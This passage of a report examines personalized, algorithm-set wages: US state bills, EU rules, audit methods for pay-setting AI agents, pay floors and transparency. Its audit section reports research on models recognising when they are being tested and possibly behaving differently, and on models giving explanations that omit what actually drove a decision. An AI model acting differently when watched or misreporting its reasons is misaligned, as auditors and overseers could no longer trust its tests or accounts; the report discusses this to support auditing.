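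Polis also warned that the bill "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices". Applied to pay, this means that the bill would have blocked some raises. Suppose software detects that a barista on $17 has updated her online CV, predicts that she will leave and recommends paying her $19. The bill would have prohibited that raise, because it depends on neither her seniority nor her tasks. Her colleague who is unlikely to leave stays on $17, although he does the same job. Paying more to people who may leave and less to people who will stay is a single policy, so a law can hardly ban the low offers without affecting the raises.

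On prices, Polis thought the bill might outlaw harmless discounts. EPIC, a privacy group that testified for the bill, replies in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted a long list of them. It did exempt loyalty programmes, student discounts, refunds and more. But Polis had anticipated this reply in his letter, quoted in Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages*. He took "little comfort" in having the state define acceptable discounts, because an acceptable one might be missing from the list.

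At ZipRecruiter, most customers would have paid less under personalized prices, but customers as a group would have been worse off. Personalized pay could likewise leave workers worse off as a group if many got small raises and a few took large cuts.

Much of this dispute was about consumer prices. The bill's sponsors presented it as part of an affordability plan, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce cited discounts and loyalty pricing when it celebrated the veto. A bill that covered only pay would have avoided the objection about discounts, but not the one about the barista's raise.

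Another objection, from economic theory, is that a ban can reduce employment. In the worked example, an employer that could sort people into two groups hired more of them without cutting anyone's pay. The Colorado bill would have prohibited this if the employer used surveillance data to form the groups.

But the employer has no reason to stop at two groups, and with four or more the workers were worse off than under the single wage. A regulator would have to know how finely each employer sorts its workers to allow the helpful version and ban the harmful one. If the aim is to protect workers' pay, a general ban is therefore safer, although it will sometimes prevent hiring that would have benefited everyone. Someone who cares mainly about total output could reasonably oppose a ban, especially if the people it kept from being hired would have no other work.

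Richards also argued that regulation should target "demonstrable harms". The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes algorithmic pay-setting as established in app-based work. That is true, but an algorithm can set pay without personalizing it, and nobody has yet proved that a company tunes pay to each worker's reservation wage. This weakens both the case for urgent action and the claim that a ban would be costly. A company such as Uber, which denies using drivers' histories to set fares, would lose little beyond the cost of proving that it doesn't.

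Finally, Richards objected that the bill let private individuals sue, which could encourage abusive lawsuits over technical mistakes. That risk is real when a definition is vague. But if only the attorney general can sue, enforcement depends on a small public office learning about pay differences that workers can't see.

### New York, California and the other states

No US state appears to have banned individualized wages. Lawmakers in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois introduced bills on AI and pay in 2025, and lawmakers in New York and Maryland did the same in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

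New York has had two such bills. One of them, Senator Rachel May's S8872, would prohibit algorithmic wage-setting and let workers sue. It went to a Senate committee on 13 January 2026, the latest action listed in Legilist's *S 8872* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the bill refers to surveillance data about "an employee", so the bill would not cover genuine contractors.

The other bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9132* (2026) from Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would stop employers from combining a wage algorithm with personal or behavioural data. Unlike the final Colorado bill, it would allow tools that use only job requirements, performance, qualifications, labour-market conditions and the local cost of living. It excludes customer reviews from "performance", so a platform could not use star ratings to adjust pay.

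Workers could claim their actual losses or $3,000 per violation, whichever was larger. Someone whose pay fell from $17 to $13.50 an hour would have to work about 857 hours to lose $3,000, so the fixed amount would make it worthwhile to sue over a short job. The employer would also have to prove that any difference in pay had only lawful causes.

New York's legislature finished its 2026 session in June, and LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09132* (2026) still lists the bill only as introduced. Lawmakers did more about prices. The New York State Senate's *Senate Advances Legislation to Strengthen Consumer Protections, Prevent Unfair Pricing Practices* (2026) describes eight bills on matters such as hidden fees, subscriptions and electronic shelf labels, but none of them regulates pay.

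Before adjourning, the legislature also passed the One Fair Price Act, which Newsday (2026) describes as a ban on using consumers' personal data to charge them different prices. Maryland and Connecticut had already passed laws against personalized pricing that year, according to Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026). These laws could protect a courier when she buys groceries, but they don't cover the pay an app offers her for a delivery.

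California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, regulates automated decisions at work. The legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), describes rules on discipline and dismissal but none on setting wages. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on software, a person must confirm the decision with other evidence.

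An earlier version was broader, defining "employment-related decision" to include decisions affecting wages, hours and the assignment of work, according to a California State Senate analysis. Lawmakers also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed references to deactivation, gig platforms' usual term for removing a worker. At one stage the bill would have entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of data behind such a decision, but the final law gives them only a description.

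The law may still limit the use of personal data to set pay in a few cases. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers may not use automated systems to break existing labour or civil rights laws, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and act against those workers. An employer that cut someone's pay because software expected her to complain about unpaid overtime could therefore be breaking the law. California rules in force since October 2025 also apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems in employment, but that law covers only discrimination based on protected traits.

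Newsom signed three other workplace laws on the same day. One restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Depending on how courts read it, this law could limit an employer that listens for desperation in a worker's voice before offering a shift. The other two concern surveillance in workplace bathrooms and notices of AI-related layoffs.

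| Measure | Status | Effect on individualized pay | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB26-1210 | Vetoed in June 2026 | Would have banned it, except for seniority and task data | Covered |
| Colorado SB26-189 | Applies from January 2027 | Requires notice, explanation and a chance of human review | Generally not covered |
| New York S8872 | Sent to committee in January 2026 | Would ban it, with exceptions | Not covered |
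| New York S9132 | Introduced, not passed | Would ban combining wage algorithms with personal data | Unclear |
| California SB 947 | Applies from July 2027 | No rule on setting wages | Not covered |

Colorado's Democrats have promised to bring back some of the ideas that Polis vetoed, and 2026 was his last full year as governor.

### Europe and the international convention

European law does not ban individualized pay either, but it gives workers more ways to find out how software sets their pay, and some of its rules protect the self-employed. The main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data whether or not someone is an employee. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the worker explicitly consents,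 but it must then let the worker contest the result and have a human intervene. Workers can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

Article 22 is hard to apply to pay because it can be unclear whether an effect is significant and whether software made the decision alone. Losing 12 cents on one ride is trivial, but a driver who lost that much on each of 5,000 rides a year would lose $600. On whether software made the decision, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's pay recommendation might also be an automated decision if managers nearly always accept it.

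Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these rights in Amsterdam. In 2021, a district court found that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings fell under Article 22. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers and ordered both companies to disclose more about their automated decisions. Those rulings helped drivers get information but did not make it unlawful to pay two drivers differently. Worker Info Exchange International has since filed a collective action in Amsterdam over dynamic pay. Because that case concerns the money drivers lost, it could produce a ruling on the pay system itself.

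The EU's Platform Work Directive has rules on automated decisions that expressly mention earnings and the pricing of individual jobs. They cover everyone who works through a digital labour platform, including the self-employed. Platforms must tell workers what kinds of data and which main parameters their systems use, including how a worker's own behaviour affects decisions. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and have a person review it. Software may still set pay under the directive, although only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

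The directive also prohibits platforms from processing some kinds of data, such as data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. The ban doesn't cover records of which trips a driver has accepted, though these may be the best available clue to her reservation wage. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a driver there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

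The EU's AI Act applies beyond platforms. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, which should include pay. It also classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. High-risk systems need risk management, records and human oversight, and employers must tell workers about the systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

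The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover a platform's simple formula that cuts the next offer by 2 percent whenever a courier accepts three jobs in a row. A system the Act covers could still offer people the least they would accept, provided the employer met its duties on oversight and records.

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and they must apply it through their own laws.

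## How could an auditor detect exploitation by a pay-setting agent?

An inspector who suspects underpayment would normally start with the payroll. In the worked example that would reveal little, because average pay is $17 whether the employer posts one rate or pays each person the least they will accept. Every worker brings in $24 an hour, so the average markdown is also the same in both cases, at 29 percent. Everyone has that markdown under a posted rate, but with individual pay it is 58 percent for the person on $10 and zero for the person on $24.

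An auditor needs to check separately whether pay for the same work differs from person to person, whether any differences follow workers' reservation wages, and whether workers earn less than they bring in. An employer that pays $16 or $18 at random treats people differently without knowing what any of them would accept. An employer can also pay workers less than they bring in by using a posted rate and no personal data.

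### Matched offers at the same moment

An auditor can check whether pay differs by person by comparing what different workers are offered for the same job at the same time. On a delivery app, several couriers could sit together and log the time and amount of every offer. A café's agent hires one person at a time, so an auditor could instead send it pairs of trained testers with equivalent CVs.

Suppose an auditor suspects that couriers who accept nearly everything get 5 percent less than choosier couriers. Matched offers also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The number of offers needed in each group is

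2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/5)² ≈ 250.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Smaller gaps need far more data: detecting a gap of 1 percent, or 12 cents on a $12 trip, would take about 6,300 offers per group.

The 250 offers have to be independent. Twenty-five offers to each of ten couriers are not, because anything unusual about one courier affects all 25 of that courier's offers. If lasting differences between couriers account for a tenth of the variation, the auditor needs about 850 offers per group, 25 to each of 34 couriers.

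Comparing two couriers' offers for the same trip takes much less data, because distance, traffic and time of day cancel out. If the gap within pairs has a standard deviation of 5 percent, about ten pairs of couriers are enough to detect an average gap of 5 percent.

A recent dispute over passenger fares shows how a company can contest a matched test. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers checked fares on more than 40 Uber and Lyft routes. Eighteen of them checked the same Uber trip in Phoenix within the same minute and saw base prices of roughly $55, $57, $58 and $60.

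Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) replies that these were different trips. Its prices can change within seconds, while the screenshots recorded only the minute. The app also holds a fare for a while after showing it, so two people could have requested fares at different moments and taken their screenshots at the same time. Phones side by side can report different positions, and a burst of requests can look like a rise in demand and push up the price.

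A better design could address most of these objections. The auditor can record the time of each request to the second to check whether the price moved during the test. If it did, everyone who asked early should see one price and everyone who asked late another. Swapping the phones' positions tests for location errors. The auditor can also include pairs of workers with nearly identical histories, since any gap between their offers cannot come from their histories and so indicates how much ordinary noise to expect.

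Uber also objects to measuring the gap between the highest and lowest price, because a single odd result can create a large gap. For workers' pay, counting how often each worker gets the lowest offer is more informative, but Gardner did not report this for the drivers in West Hollywood. Suppose seven drivers all see the same 29 rides, and exactly one of them gets the lowest offer on each. By chance, each driver would get the lowest offer about four times. If one driver gets it 12 times, the auditor should take notice, because chance would give at least one of the seven drivers 12 or more lowest offers in only about one test in 400.

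To detect whether a company uses personal data to decide who sees which job, the auditor also needs to know how many offers each worker received and how long they waited. San Francisco Public Press describes a survey in which 73 percent of drivers who had declined low fares said Uber then offered them fewer rides or kept offering only low-fare ones. That figure combines two outcomes and relies on drivers' memories. A count of offers before and after each refusal would separate the two outcomes.

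### Offers and past acceptances

To find out whether pay follows reservation wages, an auditor can test whether people who accepted more offers in the past now get lower ones. A regression estimates this relationship while holding other things fixed. A simple version is

log(offer) = a + b × past acceptance rate + c × job + d × productivity.

"Job" stands for details such as distance, place and time, and b measures how offers change with past acceptance. If b is −0.2, a courier who accepted 90 percent of her earlier offers gets about 10 percent less for the same work than an equally productive courier who accepted 40 percent.

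The auditor needs every offer, including those that workers refused. In the four-day search described earlier, the agent offered a courier $17, $13.50, $15.25 and $14.38, and she accepted only the $17 and the $15.25. Payroll would show only those two amounts, which look like an ordinary pay cut. In the full record, the offer falls after each acceptance and rises after each refusal. If the same pattern appeared across a hundred couriers, it would be hard to explain as anything other than a search for the lowest pay each would accept.

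Kala had data on about 1.9 million completed trips by 647 Uber drivers but not on refused offers, so could not rule out that choosy drivers picked better trips.

That study also has a timing problem. Its data contain one rejection rate per driver, averaged over the driver's latest three months, so many of the refusals came after the pay they are supposed to explain. A change in pay may have made drivers choosier, rather than their choosiness affecting their pay. Kala tries to correct for this by estimating what each driver's rejection rate would have been without the new pay system. An auditor with dated records could instead use the acceptances that came before each offer.

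The regression can mislead if it measures productivity poorly. If nearly every courier has a rating between 4.8 and 5, for example, ratings cannot distinguish fast couriers from slow ones, and a reward for speed may look like a reward for being choosy. Controlling for job details can also hide part of the problem, because an agent may pay everyone the same rate for a given job but send the worst jobs to people who accept everything. The auditor should therefore rerun the regression without the job details and check whether the pay gap grows.

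Past acceptances are also only one clue to a worker's reservation wage. An agent might lower its offer because an applicant mentioned overdue rent on the phone, and a regression on acceptance rates would not detect that.

### Running the agent again with one fact changed

An auditor can give a pay-setting agent the same instructions, applicant and market data hundreds of times, changing only one fact about the worker, which would be impossible with a human manager. For example, the applicant could currently earn $14 at a bakery in half the runs and $19 in the other half. The auditor needs repeated runs because language models can give different answers to identical requests. If offers to one applicant vary by 5 percent from run to run, finding a 1 percent gap takes about 400 runs of each version.

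In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used this method to study gender and race. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same, and had five language models act as recruiters and estimate a salary for each version. When told to consider the whole profile, every model gave the male versions estimates that were higher by an average of 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

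For a single CV, the difference could be in either direction. An auditor who replayed one applicant's case 400 times would learn precisely how the agent treated that person, but little about anyone else. Keita and colleagues therefore counted each candidate, not each answer, as one observation.

Changing only one fact is hard. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues used 300 of the CVs to vary the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

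The same problem arises with reservation wages. An applicant who is out of work may accept lower pay, but an agent may also take unemployment as a sign of weaker skills. An auditor could avoid this by changing something that affects only the applicant's alternatives, such as whether a café next door is hiring.

An auditor who tests whether each of twenty facts affects pay, using a 5 percent significance level, should expect about one false alarm even if the agent ignores all of them. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* compared models' salary advice for different kinds of people and found significant differences in more than 27 percent of the comparisons, well above what chance would produce.

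The auditor also has to test the model and instructions the employer uses. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the gap between men and women was about ten times as large for one model as for another.

Most of these studies ask a model for a number, whereas a pay-setting agent takes actions. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) is closer to the real task because its agents have to act through software tools. In one scenario, a company that has missed its profit targets wants to hire 20 people within ten days. The draft plan pays them 2,180 yuan a month during probation, below the legal minimum of 2,320, and the agent has to recommend final figures.

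That scenario has a clearly wrong answer, but using monopsony power is usually legal, so a single offer can't prove that an agent is using it. An auditor could adapt the test by setting the draft pay above the minimum and comparing the agent's recommendations when applicants have many other possible employers and when they have few.

### Stated reasons and suspected tests

An auditor could quickly ask the agent why it offered someone $15. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways the answer can mislead. It can leave out something that influenced the decision, or it can cite something that did not. For example, an agent might attribute a low offer to the applicant's limited experience when their debts also influenced it.

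*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations generally help people predict what the models will do, but it also reports a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. The explanation didn't mention race or marital status, yet the prediction reversed when the researchers changed the person's race from white to Black and marital status from never married to divorced.

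Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models on questions about films and people. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option was that its profile lacked a specific fact, the profile contained that fact about 32 percent of the time. In one of three sets of tests, adding a fact that really was missing changed the models' choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reasons sometimes had a bearing on the choices. An auditor can check a pay-setting agent's explanations in a similar way. If the agent attributes a low offer to lack of experience, the auditor can add two years of experience to the profile and run the agent again to see whether the offer changes.

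Running an agent again also assumes that it behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

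The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent when it did not. But suspicion did not systematically change outcomes, and in one case a model suspected a test and still carried out the unsafe instruction.

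*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and other research that found at most small effects. It adds that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

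None of these studies involved setting pay, but an auditor can check for the problem directly by giving the agent real cases from the agent's records and comparing the new offers with the original ones. If the agent originally offered applicants $15 on average but offers the same applicants $17 in the replay, the replay is a poor guide to how it behaves at work.

### Estimating the markdown from the agent's logs

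Caldwell and Oehlsen needed a field experiment to measure how Uber drivers respond to pay. An agent that tries different pay offers produces similar data as it works, so its logs may contain the best evidence of the employer's power over wages.

Suppose an agent hiring for many cafés randomly offers unemployed applicants $15 or $16. Of 1,000 people offered $15, 800 accept, and of 1,000 offered $16, 840 accept. A raise of 6.7 percent attracts 5 percent more workers, so the elasticity is 0.75 and the formula gives a markdown of 57 percent. This estimate counts only hiring. The auditor also needs to know how long people stayed, because if quits respond just as strongly to pay, the elasticity is 1.5 and the markdown is 40 percent.

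The auditor must use only pay differences that the agent created at random. Suppose the agent also offers $19 to 1,000 applicants who already have jobs, and 600 of them accept. An auditor who pooled all the offers would wrongly conclude that higher pay puts workers off. If the log does not record which offers were random, the auditor can run the agent repeatedly on identical information and see how much its offers vary.

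The most useful data may come from an agent's first weeks. Keppo and colleagues had a language model set prices for a monopolist without telling it how demand responded. It began at $1.33 to $1.50 and then tried prices as high as $5, with the explanation "Testing the upper bound of willingness-to-pay." By round 224 it had settled at $1.82, within 1 percent of the most profitable price. An auditor who had records of only the last 50 rounds would see a nearly constant price and learn almost nothing about demand. An employer that deletes its logs after three months could likewise erase all records of the period in which its agent learned what workers would accept.

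When an agent narrows down each person's reservation wage, an auditor can use its log to calculate an upper limit on that person's surplus. The courier in the four-day search refused $14.38 and accepted $15.25, so if her circumstances have not changed, she gains at most 87 cents an hour from a job that pays $15.25.

To calculate the actual markdown, which can differ from the one the elasticity implies, the auditor also needs to know how much money the work brings in. The agent's instructions may help. If a café owner authorizes the agent to pay up to $22 an hour, the work is presumably worth at least that much to her, so paying $15.25 implies a markdown of at least about 31 percent.

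An auditor of a ride-hailing app could start with the fare. In Portland, Oregon, Consumer Reports had volunteers request rides until the apps matched them with drivers from a group connected to the local drivers' union, then compared the riders' and drivers' receipts. It found that Uber and Lyft kept 43 to 49.5 percent of fares. Uber puts its share at around 20 percent after insurance and objects that the drivers earned almost nothing for driving to the pickup because they were a few feet from their passengers.

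Accounting for insurance can make a large difference to the measured markdown. Suppose a passenger pays $20 and the driver gets $11, so the company keeps 45 percent. If insuring the trip costs $5, the trip brings in $15 before the driver's pay, and the markdown is 4/15, or 27 percent. An outsider who sees only the passenger's and driver's receipts cannot correct for insurance. Even averages have become harder to find, because Uber published its worldwide share of fares every quarter only until 2025, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Unpacking Uber Lyft's Take Rates* (2025).

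### Records an employer would have to keep

Payroll records contain what people earned, but rarely why. In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that American states require employers to keep a "decision trail" as part of their payroll records. It would have three parts:

- a log of every automated action that affects pay, with its time and the rule or data that triggered it
- a history of the pay rules, including who approved each change
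- a map of where the data came from, which rules used it, and whether the employer passed it on or sold it.

The Federation wrote the proposal mainly for payroll and scheduling software, where an auditor can trace a deduction to a rule that someone configured. A pay-setting agent may have no such rule. It might read an application, hold a conversation and arrive at $15.25, so an auditor would need enough information to reconstruct that decision.

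| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The agent's goal | Whether the operator rewarded low pay, filled shifts or low turnover |
| Instructions, model version and settings, with every change | Whether a person asked for tailored offers, and how to run the agent again |
| Inputs, including the agent's own notes and the source of any bought data | What the agent knew about the worker when it made the offer |
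| Every offer, including refused and withdrawn ones, with exact times | Whether offers differed between people or followed their earlier answers |
| Every reply, including silence and anything the worker mentioned | How the agent could have learned a reservation wage |
| Human overrides and approvals | Whether managers changed offers or accepted whatever the agent recommended |

An employer with something to hide has a reason to get rid of these records. The Federation therefore proposes that when required records are missing, the authorities should presume a worker's reasonable account of her hours and pay is correct unless the employer can disprove it. This works well for a missing hour of overtime, which a worker can remember, but it would help less with tailored pay, because a courier rarely knows what anyone else was offered.

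Keeping such records also creates a risk, because a complete log of offers and replies is a list of the lowest pay each worker will accept, which another employer would want to buy. The Federation would prohibit employers and vendors from selling or sharing pay data for unrelated purposes. A rule could go further and require employers to store old logs where auditors can read them but the agent cannot.

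### Audits run by workers

Workers have already obtained some of this evidence. In Britain, drivers authorize Worker Info Exchange to file data-access requests for copies of the personal data a company holds on them. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's response for each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems.

The files included trips, payments, passenger fares and acceptance rates. They came from Uber's own records, so they would be harder for the company to dismiss than screenshots. But the files had no number linking a payment to its trip, so the researchers had to match them by time. In February 2022 the commission charges disappeared from the files and the fare field no longer showed what the passenger paid. Passenger fares returned only when dynamic pricing began a year later, so there are no figures for Uber's share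 in the year just before the change.

In the United States, the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group that collects data from gig workers, built FairFare, a tool that retrieves drivers' trip histories, including what passengers paid, once they link their Uber accounts. Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* reports that more than 800 drivers have contributed data on over 800,000 rides. The Observatory also supplied the trips for Kala's study. Several of its researchers (Rao, Dalal and colleagues) argue in a memo, *Call for Transparency in Rideshare Platform Operations*, that platforms should release more data themselves.

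Such collections would be much more useful if they included refused offers. Suppose one in ten of the 1.5 million British trips had first been refused by another driver. If the 258 volunteers were a random sample of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers there, nearly 400 of those refusals would have come from other volunteers, so the files would contain both a refused and an accepted offer for the same trip. That could be enough for a matched comparison, although the researchers would have to allow for Uber raising an offer because someone had turned it down.

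The same methods would be harder to use on a café's agent. Ten baristas cannot provide 250 independent offers, and the applicants who turned the café down have no reason to stay in touch. Workers there would need to pool their records with people the same vendor's agent had hired or rejected elsewhere.

### Who could carry out an audit

| Auditor | Powers | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
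| Labour inspectors | Can usually demand pay records and order back pay | One employer's payroll, and its decision trail if the law requires one | May have no authority over contractors and little expertise in AI |
| Competition agencies | Can usually demand documents from companies they investigate | A vendor's data on many employers | Tailored pay at one employer may fall outside their remit |
| Unions | Can bargain for information and support legal claims | Members' records and experiences | Reach few non-members and rejected applicants |
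| Outside researchers | None | Volunteers' data, matched tests and publicly available models | Companies can refuse to provide the missing data |

The powers in the table vary by country. Labour inspectors are the natural choice for auditing a single employer, but they often act only when somebody complains, and workers with tailored pay may not know they have anything to complain about. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that labour agencies and state attorneys general share a standard data request and look for warning signs, such as a jump in complaints after an employer installs a new system. It recommends reviewing individual cases and testing for patterns across the workforce. If an agent underpaid several hundred people by 50 cents an hour each, probably only the pattern tests would reveal it.

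A competition agency is better placed to estimate markdowns, because a vendor's logs may cover enough employers and applicants to measure how workers respond to pay. Unions can learn things that no log records, such as why a courier accepts bad offers when she fears the app will stop sending her work. Researchers can develop the tests and publish the results, but they can replay an employer's agent only if they have its private instructions.

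Auditors who cooperate could settle disputes that none of them can settle alone. Consumer Reports had screenshots from its volunteers but not the exact times of their requests. Uber had those times, but complained that Consumer Reports had given it only partial, redacted data that it could not match to its own records. An agency with the power to demand both sets of data could check whether the price had changed between one volunteer's request and the next.

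## Would pay floors, disclosure or bargaining limit the harm?

An audit may prove that an agent pays a courier $10 an hour for work that brings in $24, but if that is legal, the agent can keep offering her $10. A ban on individualized wages is one response, and several others could raise her pay even if her employer kept all its data.

### A floor under individual offers

In the worked example, an employer that knows all fourteen reservation wages pays each person exactly that amount and earns $98 an hour. Suppose the law sets a minimum wage of $17 an hour. The seven people who would have worked for less get $17, and the other seven still get their reservation wages. All fourteen keep their jobs, because each brings in $24 an hour. Worker surplus rises from zero to $24.50 an hour, and the employer's earnings fall to $73.50.

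A ban on individual offers would also give workers $24.50, because the employer would go back to posting $17, but it would then hire only seven people. The floor also makes some personal data worthless, since an employer that has to pay at least $17 gains nothing from learning that a courier is behind on her rent and would accept $11. It would still profit from knowing who wants $19 and who wants $22.

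The floor works this well only because everyone brings in more than $17. If the same people brought in $16 an hour on quiet weekday mornings, an employer that posts one wage would pay $13 for those hours, hire three people and leave them a surplus of $4.50. A $17 floor would end those jobs. The floor may also shut out a trainee who brings in $15, while an experienced colleague who brings in $30 and earns $17 gains nothing from it and still has a markdown of 43 percent.

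Legislators cannot see how much money each worker brings in, and they have only a rough guide from research. If workers paid $17 have a markdown of a third, they bring in $25.50, and a pay floor could rise to that amount before it reduced employment. If the markdown is 15 percent, which is closer to the long-run estimates, the floor could rise only to $20.

### New York's pay standard for drivers

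New York City has had a pay floor for Uber and Lyft drivers since 2019. Under a rule from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (NYC TLC, 2025), the minimum for each trip depends on a rate per mile, a rate per minute and a "utilization rate", the share of their time drivers spend with passengers. Lyft challenged the formula in court and lost. Since March 2026, the minimum in an ordinary car has been $1.283 a mile plus 68.1 cents a minute (NYC TLC, 2026). A five-mile trip that takes 20 minutes must pay about $20, even if the driver has accepted less in the past.

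The pay floor uses the utilization rate to compensate drivers for waiting. Suppose the city wants drivers to earn 30 cents for every minute on the app, and they have passengers half the time. The company then owes 60 cents for each minute with a passenger. If drivers have passengers 60 percent of the time, it owes only 50 cents.

This gave companies a reason to keep drivers off the app when demand was low. If 100 drivers share 50 hours of trips, they are busy half the time. If the company locks out 17 of them, the remaining 83 are busy about 60 percent of the time. Once the city updates the rate, the company pays $1,500 for those 50 hours of trips instead of $1,800. The 83 drivers still earn about $18 an hour, but the 17 locked out earn nothing.

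Drivers have complained of such lockouts since the floor began. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, accused the companies of using them to "game the rules" in Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working*. WageIndicator's *What NYC's 5% Ride-Hailing Pay Increase Really Means* attributes them to the floor's design, which covers waiting time indirectly instead of guaranteeing an hourly wage. But under an hourly guarantee, a company would have to pay every idle driver, so it would still want to keep some of them off the app.

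In June 2025 the commission raised the minimum by about 5 percent and restricted lockouts. It also stopped updating the utilization rate automatically each year, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. A company can therefore no longer count on a lockout to lower the next year's rates. The draft rules included 72 hours' notice of restrictions and 16 consecutive hours of access. One public comment on NYC Rules, the city's rule-making site, warned that companies could instead exclude drivers by setting impossible performance targets.

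The newest earnings figures cannot show how much the standard raised hourly pay. A review by NYC TLC (2026) found that drivers' median gross weekly earnings were roughly $1,100 to $1,400 between February 2025 and January 2026, in line with levels since 2021. The commission has raised the minimum rates eight times since 2019, including six increases for inflation, but weekly earnings may have stayed level because drivers had fewer trips or chose shorter hours. The figures are also before expenses and include no comparison with a city that has no pay floor.

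Passengers may bear part of the cost through higher fares. *Uber, Lyft Drivers May See Higher Wages Under NYC Plan*, in Transport Topics, reports that Uber warned the 2025 proposal would make rides more expensive and had earlier suggested cutting drivers' base pay because gasoline was cheaper. A company with a large markdown could absorb some of a pay rise, but the rule doesn't require it to. Waiting times could rise or fall, because better pay brings more drivers onto the app while lockouts remove them. The city's earnings data don't show the effect on fares or waiting times. Measuring it would require trip records from New York and a similar city without a floor, covering the months before and after a change in the rates.

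### Telling workers what others earn

A barista who finds out that a colleague earns $20 an hour can ask for $20 too. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad‐Hurson, 2023) shows how such requests can lower average pay. Suppose a café has five baristas earning $17 an hour, and an applicant who would bring in $24 an hour asks for $20. If her pay stays secret, the café makes $4 an hour by hiring her. If the other five will find out and demand $20 too, their raises cost $15 an hour and the café loses $11. The café therefore refuses, and she has good reason to believe it won't give in.

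Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested their model on American state laws that protect workers' right to discuss pay with colleagues. They found that wages fell by about 2 percent after the laws took effect, with the smallest fall among workers with little individual bargaining power. Most couriers are in that position, because they see an offer on a screen and can only accept or refuse it. They have few negotiated gains to lose, and comparing offers might at least reveal that an app was tailoring them to each courier.

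Publishing pay in job advertisements has a different effect, because it shows workers what other employers pay. Suppose a barista earning $17 believes that no café nearby pays more, when one of them pays $19. Her employer can keep her for $17 until she finds out. An advertisement that states the $19 wage raises her reservation wage without changing either job.

In January 2021 Colorado became the first American state to require pay information in job postings. *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (Arnold, Quach and Taska, 2025) compared it with states that had no such law. The share of Colorado postings that included pay rose from about 35 percent to nearly 70 percent. Among jobs that had shown pay both before and after the law, posted pay rose by 3.6 percent. Worker-reported pay rose by 1.3 percent, or 22 cents an hour on a $17 wage. Average wages in official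 records, which covered Colorado and the states and cities that later passed similar laws, also rose by 1.3 percent.

Employers that had always published pay raised it about as much as those that had just started publishing it, which suggests that Colorado's law increased competition between firms. Arnold and colleagues found no loss of jobs. Colorado raised its minimum wage from $12 to $12.32 on the day the law took effect, but 26 states also raised theirs that day, and the study includes checks on better-paid jobs.

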